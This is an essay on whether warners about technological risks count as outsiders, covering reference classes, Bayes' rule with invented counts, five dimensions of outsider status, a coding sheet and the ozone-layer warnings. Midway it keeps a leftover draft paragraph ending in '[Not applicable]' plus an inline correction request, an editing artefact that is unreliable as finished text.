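# Who counts as an outsider among people who warn about technological risks

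## Why does it matter whether a warner was an outsider?

A technological risk warning is a public or documented claim, made before it is generally accepted, that a technology or its by-products will cause serious harm. The warner is the person or group that makes the claim. In 1974, chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would thin the ozone layer. Climate scientists have warned about carbon dioxide for decades, and a mix of philosophers, entrepreneurs and computer scientists now warns about artificial intelligence. Most people cannot check the chemistry or the computer science themselves, so they consider who is giving the warning. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* points out that most people who are forming a view of AI risk have some inclination to defer to those they respect or regard as experts. Warners without the usual standing are hard to judge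 this way, and people have drawn opposite lessons from history about how to respond to them.

Some people argue that we should listen to an outsider's warning because outsiders have been right before. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* opens with a draper who was the first to observe bacteria, a clockmaker who solved the problem of longitude and a musician who discovered Uranus. In *Fringe Theories*, the philosopher of science Gradowski (2024) reports that nearly all the ideas she has studied that scientists first ridiculed and later accepted came from people outside the field or outside any institution. Her best-known case is Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist with a degree in astronomy, who read geology for a few months before he announced that the continents move. Richard Clarke, once the chief counter-terrorism adviser in the White House, makes a related argument about disasters.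 In their book *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and Eddy examined disasters that somebody had foreseen, including Hurricane Katrina and Fukushima, and then considered people who were warning about AI and other threats at the time of writing. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke judges that the experts whose advice we now neglect are "very likely to be right".

Others argue that a warning from an outsider who contradicts experts can be ignored because most such outsiders are wrong. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, holds that most mavericks who think they have evidence against a consensus are mistaken, and adds that most crackpots can also tell a story of persecution. Gradowski quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan making a similar point: people laughed at Columbus and Fulton, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". The roboticist Rodney Brooks used the argument against Elon Musk in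 July 2017. He told an audience at MIT that the people raising the alarm about AI "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. The law professor Ryan Calo wrote much the same that year in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

Both arguments are claims about frequency, though people usually support them with a handful of examples. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticized the argument that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and coffee was fine. He admitted that his own side, people who worry about AI, does this too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to get one. Each story shows only that a certain kind of mistake has happened at least once, which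 was already well known. Alexander argued that someone would have to show whether needless panics or neglected dangers are more common, and he placed that task somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle". That is a little too pessimistic, because a few people have tried.

### What a count would have to contain

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out a certain way, and the base rate is the share of those cases that did turn out that way. For example, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reviewed 31 public controversies about health and technology from 1948 to 1971 and, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, found 18 of the warnings valid, a base rate of 58 per cent. The hit rate is the share of warnings that proved true. It can be calculated for the whole class, where it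 equals the base rate, or for part of the class, such as the warnings that came from outsiders.

The choice of reference class can greatly change a risk estimate. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the danger from AI that surpasses people in general ability, including earlier inventions, extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, and product recalls. His starting estimate for human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined them.

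The last term is the likelihood ratio: how much more common a feature is among true warnings than among false ones. Here the feature is "the warner was an outsider". The ratio enters through Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. (Odds of 1 to 4 mean one true warning for every four false ones, a probability of 20 per cent.)

posterior odds that the warning is true = prior odds × likelihood ratio

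likelihood ratio = share of true warnings that came from outsiders ÷ share of false warnings that came from outsiders

The prior odds come from the base rate, without any information about the warner. The posterior odds are the updated odds after learning that the warner was an outsider. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Invented counts | True | False | All |
|---|---|---|---|
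| Warner an outsider | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Warner an insider | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| All warnings | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The prior odds that a warning is true are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Outsiders gave 12 of the 20 true warnings (60 per cent) and 60 of the 80 false ones (75 per cent), so the likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. The posterior odds that an outsider's warning is true are therefore 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, or 1 to 5, which is a probability of one in six, about 17 per cent. The table gives the same result, since 12 of the 72 outsider warnings were true.

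In this invented world, 12 outsiders gave warnings that proved true, and each side can quote a true statistic about them. People who want outsiders heard can say that most of the 20 warnings that proved true came from outsiders. Their opponents can say that five out of six of the 72 outsiders were wrong. Yet learning that the warner was an outsider lowers the probability that the warning is true only from 20 per cent to 17, which is hardly worth an argument.

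Real arguments are weaker than the invented one because they seldom fill in the whole table. A book of foreseen disasters covers only the "true" column, as does a list of amateur geniuses. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists many warnings from the other column, including global irradiation, mass starvation and exhausted mines, with fear of AI as the latest entry. Bayesian Investor (2018), who picks stocks for a living, noticed this problem when reviewing Clarke and Eddy's book. The book praises a person who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but the reviewer argues that thousands of similarly competent people are always warning about some company, and that the good warnings look too much like the bad ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, which barely changes the odds.

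Gradowski has an answer to the low hit rate. Scientists starve fringe theories of attention, so of course most of them come to nothing, and one can't infer much from the failures. I think this is a better defence of theories than of warnings. [Not applicable]

*Correction: the paragraph just above contains a stray first-person sentence and a stray bracket. Please replace it with the next one.*

Gradowski argues that one can't infer much from the low hit rate, because scientists give fringe theories so little attention that most of them come to nothing. This argument works better for theories than for warnings. A theory that nobody works on stays unproven, but a bank's collapse confirms the warning even if nobody funded the person who gave it. The argument still has some force for slow harms, such as a chronic disease that only a large study would detect.

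### Three decisions before anyone can count

Anyone who wants to fill in the table must decide what a warning is, when it counts as vindicated, and who is an outsider.

It is not always obvious what counts as a warning. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment, and counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a government had acted on it. This excluded the scare that linked coffee to pancreatic cancer, though it was a warning in the ordinary sense. Private warnings are even harder to count. Clarke describes a data scientist who repeatedly told the credit agency Equifax that hackers could get in. Such a warning can be counted only if somebody kept a record, and people have more reason to look for that record after a disaster than when nothing has gone wrong.

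It is harder to judge whether a warning proved right. Hansen and Tickner accepted only four of their 88 cases as false positives (swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight). They classed about a third as real risks and about another third as cases where "the jury is still out", because they called an alarm false only if they had at least "high confidence" that there was no harm. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real. The dispute is largely about how to classify undecided cases. If the undecided third were counted as false positives, the total would rise from four to more than thirty.

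A warning that people heed can also look like a warning that failed. An essay in Palladium treats pollution as a doom that never came, because industry built scrubbers and better landfills and replaced the chemicals that damage ozone, but it also notes that most wealthy countries mandated such improvements. Whether a warning looks wrong also depends on how large a claim it is taken to make. In *the doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 lists warners who are usually thought foolish, including those who said that machines would put textile workers out of work. Machines did put a great many hand weavers out of work, so these warners look foolish only if they are judged by whether civilisation survived.

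Writers on both sides decide who counts as an outsider almost without noticing. Works in Progress allows an outsider to be someone from another discipline, someone outside established institutions, or someone too young to belong to the senior establishment, which includes nearly every doctoral student. Gradowski's list of outsiders includes Ignaz Semmelweis, the pioneer of antiseptic handwashing, although he was an obstetrics assistant in a Vienna hospital and so worked in the field he was trying to change. Calo applies different tests in two versions of a sentence about AI. The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win* quotes him as saying that claims of an AI apocalypse come almost exclusively from people with "no formal training in the field". In the law review, he writes that the same people "lack work experience in the field". Someone can have training without work experience,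 or the reverse, and can also be an outsider by discipline, funding or politics.

In the invented table, changing the test for who counts as an outsider can change the hit rates even though the warnings and their outcomes stay the same. Suppose that five of the 12 outsiders who proved right had a relevant degree but no job in the field. They are outsiders under a test of employment but insiders under a test of credentials. If the test changes from employment to credentials and none of the false warners changes group, the outsiders' hit rate falls from 17 per cent to 10 (7 of 67), and the insiders' rises from 29 per cent to 39 (13 of 33).

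### Whose standing is in question

Up to three people may count as the warner, so one has to choose among them before asking whether the warner was an outsider. A discoverer finds an effect, a warner says that it will do serious harm, and a publicist brings the claim to a wide audience. One person can be all three. Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at a London teaching hospital, published the small 1998 study that wrongly suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, and he also took the alarm to the press.

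More often, some people do the research and others bring it to public attention. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) turned the insecticide DDT into a public issue, but other people had done the studies she drew on. According to Resources, Mazur describes her as a highly sophisticated writer with some scientific training who was not a research scientist at an institution and wrote as a journalist and a citizen. The DDT warning counts as an outsider's if Carson represents it, but mostly as insiders' if the biologists who had counted the dead birds represent it.

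Popular lists of warners probably favour publicists, because people remember them, and a publicist needs a gift for writing or a famous name more than a post in the right department. Palladium's account of overpopulation centres on Paul Ehrlich, a zoologist, because his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* popularized the fear. Its account of cobalt bombs, weapons that would spread long-lasting fallout, centres on Szilard, a nuclear physicist and clearly an insider. A list of famous warners is therefore weak evidence of who noticed a danger first.

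### Outsiders and dissenters

A dissenter rejects the majority view of a field, whether or not they belong to that field. Luc Montagnier, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV, was an insider by training and employment. He was also a dissenter on the cause of AIDS, and Gradowski names him among the proponents of non-viral theories. A newspaper columnist who repeats what nearly every climatologist thinks is an outsider but not a dissenter.

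Distinguishing outsiders from dissenters clarifies what two famous arguments support. Lewis argues that a consensus of experts tends to be right more often than the experts who dissent from it, and he applies this to fully qualified dissenters as well as amateurs. His argument gives no reason to distrust an outsider who agrees with the field. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke insists that his prophets must be recognised experts in the field of the warning, and rules out "any old person off the street". His cases support, at most, listening to insiders whom officials have ignored. When Brooks complained that Musk did not work in AI, he was objecting to an outsider. Whether Musk was also a dissenter depends on what AI researchers believed in 2017, which needs separate evidence.

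## In what ways can a warner be an outsider?

Outsiders differ from dissenters in being defined by their position rather than their opinions. People who call a warner an outsider usually mean that the warner lacks the right qualifications, belongs to the wrong discipline, has no post in the right institution, takes money from an unusual source, or has politics that the people in charge do not share. Most people care about these facts because of what they suggest about the warner, as a degree suggests skill and a post suggests access to information.

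Writers often treat the five as one, as Works in Progress does. To count outsiders, someone has to assign each case to a category by a stated rule. The rule should be clear enough that two people applying it to the same biography reach the same answer.

### Credentials

A warner is an outsider by credentials if he or she lacks the degree or professional qualification that most of the people judging the question hold. The coder first lists those people, such as the members of an official committee or the referees of a journal, and notes which qualification most of them held. The coder looks up the warner's qualifications only after that, because a coder who starts with the warner can too easily find something the warner lacked.

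The clockmaker John Harrison is a clear example of an outsider, although he was an inventor and not a warner. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea, and Harrison, a self-taught craftsman, worked on the problem for fifty years. *Deconstructing the Outsider Puzzle* (Cattani, Ferriani and Lanza, 2017) calls him a "non-certified outsider", a newcomer with no formal certificate of expertise, such as a university degree. The paper also uses "outsider" more broadly for anyone who has not been active in a field and so does not feel bound by its conventions. A physics professor who takes up biology is an outsider in this broader sense, but has a formal certificate.

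Cattani and colleagues argue that being an outsider both helped and hurt Harrison. He was free to try an approach that the astronomers had written off, but he lacked the usual marks of credibility. Isaac Newton, the Board of Longitude's leading scientific adviser, told the Admiralty in 1721 that the answer would come from astronomers, not watchmakers. People use credentials to judge skill, and in this case credentials were misleading. The three scholars use the case to illustrate their theory, not to test it.

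Rachel Carson is harder to classify because her status depends on whom she is compared with. She had a master's degree in zoology but lacked the doctorate that most research biologists had, which made her a slight outsider among them. She may not have been an outsider at all compared with the officials who approved the spraying of DDT.

Many people have the right credentials and are still ignored. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) examines physicists whose theories the mainstream ignores. Many of them are well qualified, hold university posts and have published in mainstream journals. A coder should record them as insiders by credentials, because their opinions are what set them apart.

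### Field

A warner is an outsider by field if they trained and work outside the responsible field, which is the discipline that had authority over the disputed question at the date of the warning. The coder writes down the question as the warner put it, identifies the discipline whose textbooks and committees people treated as the authority on it, and checks the warner's career up to that date. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) describes insiders as scientists "raised in the language, lore and research habits of a field", which they acquire through education, mentorship and practice. A coder can look for all three in a biography. Alfred Wegener had none of them in geology when he announced that the continents move, so he is a clear outsider by field.

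Requiring that an outsider "trained and works" in another field is stricter than requiring only one of the two. *Outsiders as Innovators in the Life Sciences* (2013), Harman and Dietrich's introduction to their edited book about outsiders in biology, counts anyone "trained or practicing" in another discipline who then moved into biology. Under this rule Francis Crick, who trained as a physicist, remains an outsider however long he works on genes, whereas under the stricter rule he stops being one when biology becomes his job. The book also places Robert MacArthur among the outsiders from mathematics, although his doctorate was in ecology.

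Linus Pauling, a chemist who warned in the 1950s that fallout from nuclear tests would cause birth defects and cancer, is a borderline case. He had worked for years on proteins, and his laboratory had traced an inherited blood disease to a faulty molecule, but he had never done the breeding experiments by which geneticists measured radiation damage. He was an outsider if the responsible field is radiation genetics, but at least partly an insider if it is biology in general. Harman and Dietrich call people who cross from one branch of biology to another "insider-outsiders", such as Ilya Metchnikoff, who went from embryology to the study of immunity. A coder who divides the sciences more finely will count more outsiders.

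Sometimes the responsible field does not exist yet. Gregor Mendel had little or no formal training in anything called biology, but hardly anyone in the 1860s did. Harman and Dietrich leave open whether a field begins when somebody coins its name, when its practitioners found a society or when universities start to teach it. New technologies raise the same problem, because nobody has trained in their dangers yet. In such cases a coder should write "none" for the responsible field. Calling the warner an outsider by field would be misleading, since everybody who disagreed with the warner was an outsider too.

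This dimension represents how much relevant knowledge a warner has. Whether people judge better from inside a field or from a distance is a separate question that requires evidence about who turned out to be right.

### Employment

A warner is an outsider by employment if they had no job in a particular institution, such as a university, a government agency or the industry concerned. The coder names the institution and checks whether it employed the warner on the date of the warning.

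The data scientist who told Equifax that hackers could get in was an insider because they worked there. People care about employment because it gives access to records, equipment and colleagues, and few people outside Equifax could have known what its defences looked like. Carson was an outsider to the federal government in 1962, because she had left her job at the US Fish and Wildlife Service ten years earlier to write full time.

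Many people at universities are between insiders and outsiders. Hackett's *The Plight of Academic Marginals* describes scientists with doctorates who are neither postdocs (researchers on temporary posts after the doctorate) nor full members of the faculty, and who have titles such as "assistant research anatomist". The ones he interviewed had good publications and federal grants but an ambiguous status in the institution. A coder who cares about access should probably call them insiders, because they work in the laboratories, but one who wants to know whether the university stood behind a warning might decide otherwise.

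### Funding

A warner is an outsider by funding if none of the bodies that normally paid for work on the question at the time paid for the work behind the warning. The coder lists these bodies and then looks for any such payment.

Andrew Wakefield is a clear case of an outsider by funding. Lawyers preparing a claim against vaccine manufacturers were already paying him when he published his 1998 study, and lawyers do not normally fund vaccine research. People tend to trust outsiders by funding because they assume such people have no stake in the findings, but Wakefield's funders had a strong one. A coder therefore needs to record who paid a warner as well as who did not.

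Insiders can have a personal stake too. Cattani and colleagues recount that Nevil Maskelyne, an astronomer competing for the longitude reward, became Astronomer Royal and so gained a seat on the Board of Longitude, which judged Harrison's clocks. Harrison complained of a conflict of interest. His own position was ambiguous, because the board paid him for work on his clocks, which makes him an insider by funding, but he had to struggle for years before it accepted the result.

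The usual sources of funding also change over time. Heinze and Muench (2016), in *Editors' Introduction*, report that commentators commonly think public research increasingly depends on outside grants awarded by peer review, and that such grants tend to favour mainstream, cautious projects. If that is right, some people are outsiders by funding because reviewers disliked their dissenting ideas and turned down their applications. A coder who sees only the missing grant will then record a difference of opinion as a difference of position.

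### Political stance

A warner is a political outsider if their politics or associations differ from those of the people who decide on the matter. This is the hardest test to apply. The coder names the deciders, then looks for documents from before the warning that show, for example, a party membership, a candidacy, a signed petition or an office in a campaigning group. The warning itself can't count as evidence, because then anyone who warned a government about something it wanted to keep doing would be a political outsider.

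Pauling, who was borderline by field, is a clear case here. In 1952 the US State Department refused him a passport for a scientific meeting in London because it suspected him of communist sympathies, and the same government was deciding on nuclear tests. Carson's case is again less clear. She moved among conservationists but had no political career. A lawyer for Velsicol, a pesticide maker, wrote to her publisher hinting that attacks on the chemical industry served the communist bloc, but a coder can learn very little about Carson from an opponent's hint. It is also unclear which deciders the coder should name, since President Kennedy asked his science advisers to look into pesticides after her work appeared, while the Department of Agriculture defended its spraying.

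A warner can be an outsider in political stance, which serves as a proxy for shared assumptions. Officials and scientists with the same politics may take the same things for granted, for instance that companies test their products properly, and someone with different politics may not. That person will have assumptions too, so comparing politics can only establish that their assumptions differ from the group's.

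Harman and Dietrich leave religion, ethnicity, gender and character out of the five dimensions, though they say each offers fascinating examples. Someone who thinks officials ignored a warner because she was a woman would need to add a column for gender.

### Outside of what?

A warner is an outsider only in relation to something, such as a university or an industry. In *Studying marginalised physical sciences*, a historian's account of sciences at the edge of the mainstream, Johnston points out that marginality exists only in relation to some definition of the mainstream. The label may simply repeat the categories of established practitioners, or the ones that historians find convenient.

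Employment and funding are the clearest example, because a coder can get opposite answers about whether the same person is an outsider. Suppose three chemists warn that a new fuel additive is poisonous.

| Warner | Employment, against the university | Employment, against the oil industry | Funding, against public research bodies | Funding, against the oil industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist in an oil company's laboratory | Outside | Inside | Outside | Inside |
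| Professor on a public grant | Inside | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Professor whose laboratory an oil company pays for | Inside | Outside | Outside | Inside |

The company chemist in the table has no university post, so both people who admire outsiders and people who distrust them can call the chemist one. The professor with company money has the same kind of job as the professor on a public grant but the same source of funding as the company chemist. Classifying each of the three only as an outsider or not would hide most of these differences.

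The coder's reason for asking should determine which body a warner is classed as inside or outside. If the coder wants to know who had access to the toxicity tests, the relevant body is the company that ran them. If the coder is worried about financial interest, it is the industry that would lose money. The company chemist is an insider to both, which should make a reader trust the chemist more for being better informed but less for not being as free to speak.

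Harrison was an outsider to several groups at once, rather than to a single "establishment". The Board of Longitude included members of the astronomers' community, politicians and high-ranking naval officers, and Cattani and colleagues treat these as three audiences with different attitudes to a clock. The Longitude Act left the final word on the trials to the astronomers, who had the most reason to prefer their own method of finding longitude. People in a dispute can also choose the body that suits them, which is one form of what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn calls boundary-work, drawing the line between science and non-science in one's own favour.

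### Degrees and dates

Most of the borderline cases above are hard only because the tests allow just a yes or a no. *Atypicality* (Cutolo and Ferriani, 2023), a review of 129 works on people and products that fit their category badly, starts from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that categories are graded. People see some things as typical members, some as clearly not members, and many as somewhere in between. "Insider" is surely a graded category too.

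Researchers have found ways to code degrees of outsider status. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied scientists who competed to solve companies' research problems, and used the scientists' own judgement of how far their expertise lay from the problem. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* used a coarser scale. It traced who proposed improvements to two measures of scientific influence, the journal impact factor and the h-index, and sorted their organisations into core, semi-peripheral, peripheral and isolated. About a third of the improvements came from the core, 45 to 50 per cent from peripheral or isolated organisations, and the rest from the semi-periphery. With only two categories, the result would have depended heavily on where the researchers put the semi-periphery.

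The same study graded each organisation by its position in the years before it published its improvement, not by the position it reached afterwards. Researchers who code warnings should do the same, because status can change quickly. Harman and Dietrich describe George Price, who had trained in nuclear chemistry and drifted through several careers before he worked out an equation about evolution. He walked into University College London off the street with the equation and had an honorary research position within the hour. He had made the discovery as an outsider, but by the time he published it he was partly an insider, at least by employment.

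An insider can also become an outsider. Collins and colleagues examined arXiv, the online server where physicists post papers before publication. Since 1996 its moderators have diverted papers they consider less worthy of attention into a section called general physics, which receives about 30 papers a month, compared with some 3,500 in the specialist sections. Some authors posted freely in the specialist sections early in their careers but later had their papers permanently diverted. A newcomer now needs either the right sort of academic affiliation or the endorsement of established authors. The server's founder, Paul Ginsparg, described the community as the people he and his colleagues know and respect, and others whom those people refer to them. Collins and colleagues call such criteria essentially social, and note that a member of the public who downloads a paper from general physics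 would not know that physicists treat it differently.

A warner's status has to be judged as of their first documented warning, because a warning often changes the warner's position. They may lose their job over it, or become famous and get a professorship. If a researcher takes the status from an obituary, people who were right will tend to look like insiders, because being right often helps a person become one.

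### Merton's objection to using one status

Groups in conflict tend to turn insider and outsider positions into rules about who can know what. In *Insiders and Outsiders*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1972) described two such rules. According to the Insider doctrine, members of a group have privileged access to certain knowledge, which outsiders cannot get because of their social position. According to the Outsider doctrine, detachment gives outsiders the better view. His main example was the call for a "black social science", and he thought doctrines based on sex, age, religion or nationality worked the same way.

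Merton's objection rests on the idea of a status set, meaning all the positions that one person holds at the same time. The company chemist who warns about the fuel additive might also be a trade union member and a parent in a town downwind of the refinery. If only people inside the industry can understand its products, the chemist is an insider and the neighbours are outsiders. If only people who breathe the fumes can understand the harm, which is an equally justified claim, the chemist and the neighbours are both insiders, and the company's directors, who live elsewhere, are outsiders. The doctrine contains no reason for preferring one status to another, which is why Merton called doctrines built on a single status "necessarily unstable and inadequate".

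Merton's argument works well against the view that one status settles who can know something. It does not refute the more modest claim that a particular status makes people somewhat more likely to be right about a particular kind of question. Testing that claim would require counting cases separately for each status. Merton ended by discussing how insiders and outsiders exchange and combine what they know, and he did not conclude that the distinction was useless.

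### The dispute over marginal scientists

Sociologists have already tried to count the outsiders among people who make scientific discoveries. They called them "marginal" scientists and suspected that they made more than their share of discoveries. Jeppesen and Lakhani trace the idea to Joseph Ben-David, who wrote in 1960 that outsiders usually make the inventions that affect an occupation, because its customs do not bind them. Studies of molecular biology and protein crystallography in the 1970s seemed to support the idea. Gieryn and the historian Richard Hirsh described the supposed advantage as "a useful ignorance of prevailing assumptions and theories".

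In 1983 Gieryn and Hirsh examined the idea among X-ray astronomers in "Marginality and Innovation in Science". The field was still young, having grown up mainly in the 1960s after physicists began sending detectors above the atmosphere on rockets. Hirsh's history of the subject, *Glimpsing an invisible universe*, has a chapter entitled "Migrants and money". Because many X-ray astronomers had come from other fields, such a background would do little to distinguish the innovators.

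Marginality was difficult to measure. Jeppesen and Lakhani, who returned to the dispute 25 years later, cite Gieryn and Hirsh for the view that scientists can be marginal in two ways. Some come from a different technical field. Others are marginal because of social attributes: their age, their institution, or the standing of the university where they earned their degree. These measures can easily give different results. A young physicist from a famous university who takes up astronomy is marginal by field and age but central by institution and degree.

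Two critics replied to Gieryn and Hirsh in *Social Studies of Science* in 1984. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton called his reply "Is the Marginality Effect All That Marginal?", which suggests that Gieryn and Hirsh had found the effect to be weak. Handberg (1984) wrote the other, "Response to Gieryn and Hirsh". Gieryn and Hirsh answered both in "Marginalia", but the exchange settled little. In 2009, Jeppesen and Lakhani still wrote of a debate about how to measure marginality and how much it matters, and they described the results for age, institution and degree as mixed.

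"Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search" measures two kinds of marginality separately. "Technical marginality" is the distance between a scientist's expertise and the problem. "Social marginality" is measured by whether the scientist is a woman, on the ground that the scientific establishment has tended to exclude women. Each was related to success independently of the other, which a single combined score could not have shown. But the study looked at contests in which a company could check the answer, and that is seldom possible with a warning. Measuring the two separately therefore carries over to warners more readily than the result does.

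The old list of measures that Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to the sociologists only partly matches the five dimensions. Both include field, and the standing of a person's degree and institution is close to credentials and employment. The list also includes age, which is not one of the five dimensions, but it leaves out funding and politics. Those omissions are reasonable, because people arguing over a warning ask almost at once who paid for it, which they seldom do with a discovery.

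### A coding sheet

Each copy of the sheet below covers one warner and one warning. A person who gave two warnings ten years apart gets two sheets, and if the discoverer, the warner and the publicist were different people, each gets a separate sheet. In the second column, the coder names the body with which the warner is compared. The entry is "inside", "partly outside", "outside" or "unknown", or, for field only, "not applicable" if no responsible field existed. "Unknown" will be common for funding, since few people leave a record of who paid them, and a coder should not enter "inside" because the record is missing. The reason should cite a document and describe the warner's position at the date on the sheet.

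| Item | Measured against | Entry | Reason for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | – | | |
| Date of the first documented warning | – | | |
| Responsible field at that date | – | | |
| Credentials | People who judged the question: | | |
| Field | Responsible field, as above | | |
| Employment | Institution: | | |
| Funding | Usual sources of money: | | |
| Political stance | People who decided on the matter: | | |

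## Were the scientists who warned about the ozone layer outsiders?

The ozone layer lies mostly in the stratosphere, 10 to 50 kilometres above the ground, and absorbs the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. In 1970 and 1971 several people warned that exhaust from supersonic airliners, which Boeing was developing with money from the US government, would thin the layer. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned of similar damage from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1985 a British team reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut the production of CFCs. The CFC warning is one of the clearest cases of a warning about a technological risk that proved true, but whether it came from outsiders depends on which of the five tests a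 coder applies.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

In 1930 the geophysicist Sydney Chapman explained how sunlight maintains the ozone layer. Ultraviolet light splits an ordinary oxygen molecule (O₂) into two atoms, and each atom joins another oxygen molecule to form ozone (O₃). Ultraviolet light also splits ozone, but the freed atom nearly always joins an oxygen molecule and makes ozone again. Ozone disappears for good only when a free atom reacts with an ozone molecule to form two oxygen molecules.

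That loss turned out to be too slow. Johnston (1981), in *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy*, recalls a calculation from 1966 in which Chapman's reactions gave three to four times as much ozone as instruments found. Something else had to be destroying it, and researchers suspected catalysts, substances that speed up a reaction and come out of it unchanged. Chlorine is one such catalyst, and it works in two reactions:

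Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, forming ordinary oxygen and releasing the chlorine to start again. As in Chapman's slow step, one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom become two ordinary oxygen molecules. According to Bonolis, in *F. Sherwood Rowland*, a single chlorine atom can remove about 100,000 ozone molecules this way.

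CFCs carry chlorine to the stratosphere because they are so stable. They hardly dissolve in rain, visible light passes through them, and the oxidizing gases of the lower air do not react with them. They drift up to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone and oxygen that block short-wave ultraviolet light, and there the light breaks off a chlorine atom. Rowland and Molina estimated that an average molecule of one common CFC would last 40 to 55 years, and one of another 75 to 150 years, so the damage would continue long after people stopped using the gases.

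### Which field had authority over ozone?

Meteorologists and atmospheric physicists did most of the research on the stratosphere, measuring ozone from the ground and tracking the movement of air. Chapman published his theory with the Royal Meteorological Society. But working out what removed the ozone required the rates of dozens of reactions, which chemists measure in laboratories, and a wrong rate could make a forecast badly wrong. In March 1971 two atmospheric scientists, Park and London, calculated that nitrogen oxides from a fleet of supersonic aircraft would reduce ozone by 1.8 per cent. Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, noticed that their rate for one well-known reaction was 10,000 times too large. He repeated the calculation with the right value and a newly published rate for another reaction, and found a loss of 49 per cent. Later experiments showed that the newly published rate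 was also quite wrong.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for much research in chemistry, ran workshops to bring chemists and meteorologists together. Johnston describes the subject as one that "cuts across several scientific disciplines" and says it was still primitive in 1970. A coder could therefore argue that no responsible field existed yet. But meteorology and atmospheric physics had the journals, the instruments and the seats on the advisory panels, so the codings below treat them as the responsible field.

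The other standards for comparison are a doctorate in a natural science, a post in a university or government body, and funding from government agencies. The scientists' political stance is compared with that of the US administration and Congress, who made the decisions, except in the British case.

### The warnings about supersonic aircraft

One of the first prominent warnings came from a member of the Nixon administration. In May 1970 Russell Train, a lawyer who chaired the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, told a Senate committee that 500 supersonic aircraft could raise the amount of water in the stratosphere by 50 to 100 per cent over a period of years, and that the water would destroy some of the ozone. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) quotes a Senate aide who said that Train had given the "stamp of seriousness" to fears that people had dismissed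 as scare stories. Train was an insider by employment, funding and politics but an outsider by credentials and field, although the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, a fellow member of the council, sat beside him. Later that year a scientist at Boeing's research laboratory published a model in which water from a large fleet reduced ozone by 3.8 per cent.

James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, had much better scientific standing than Train. The curriculum vitae printed with *Statement by Dr. James E. McDonald* lists degrees in chemistry, meteorology and physics, and posts as senior physicist and professor of meteorology. In March 1971 he told a House subcommittee that the aircraft could cause 10,000 additional cases of skin cancer a year. In a history column, Kurlander writes that some legislators doubted McDonald's reliability because he also studied UFOs. McDonald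 had spent years urging scientists to take UFO reports seriously, and thought some of them might describe alien craft.

The record supports 1971 as the year of the hearing, though some retellings give 1970. UFO Scans' *Hearings Before a Subcommittee of the Committee on Appropriations, House of Representatives*, a computer-generated summary of the transcript, dates the hearings to March 1971 and names McDonald and the former interior secretary Stewart Udall among the critics who testified. An archive catalogue dates Udall's *Statement of Stewart L. Udall before the Transportation Subcommittee, House Appropriations Committee* (1971) to 2 March. The mockery is best known from later accounts, which attribute it to Silvio Conte, a congressman whose Massachusetts district had factories that stood to gain from the project. According to these accounts, he remarked that a man who believed in little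 green men was not a credible witness.

McDonald had foreseen this sort of attack years earlier. According to Project 1947, a website on the history of UFO research, he asked a UFO group in 1960 to keep his name off a joint statement. He was in a dispute with the Air Force over missile sites at the time and expected it to use the statement to discredit him. That dispute is the main reason to count him as partly an outsider by political stance, though he was plainly an insider by credentials, field and employment.

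McDonald's interest in UFOs does not fit any of the five dimensions. It made him a dissenter on a different subject. Conte's inference was not absurd, since someone who judges evidence badly on one question may do so on another, but it was a poor reason to ignore a calculation that others could check. Kurlander reports that a large group of reputable scientists supported McDonald's estimates. The calculation did have a weakness unrelated to UFOs. It relied on the theory that water vapour was the main destroyer of ozone, and later measurements put the rates of the key reactions at about a tenth of what this required. McDonald was probably wrong about how aircraft would thin the ozone layer, but he was right that a thinner layer means more skin cancer.

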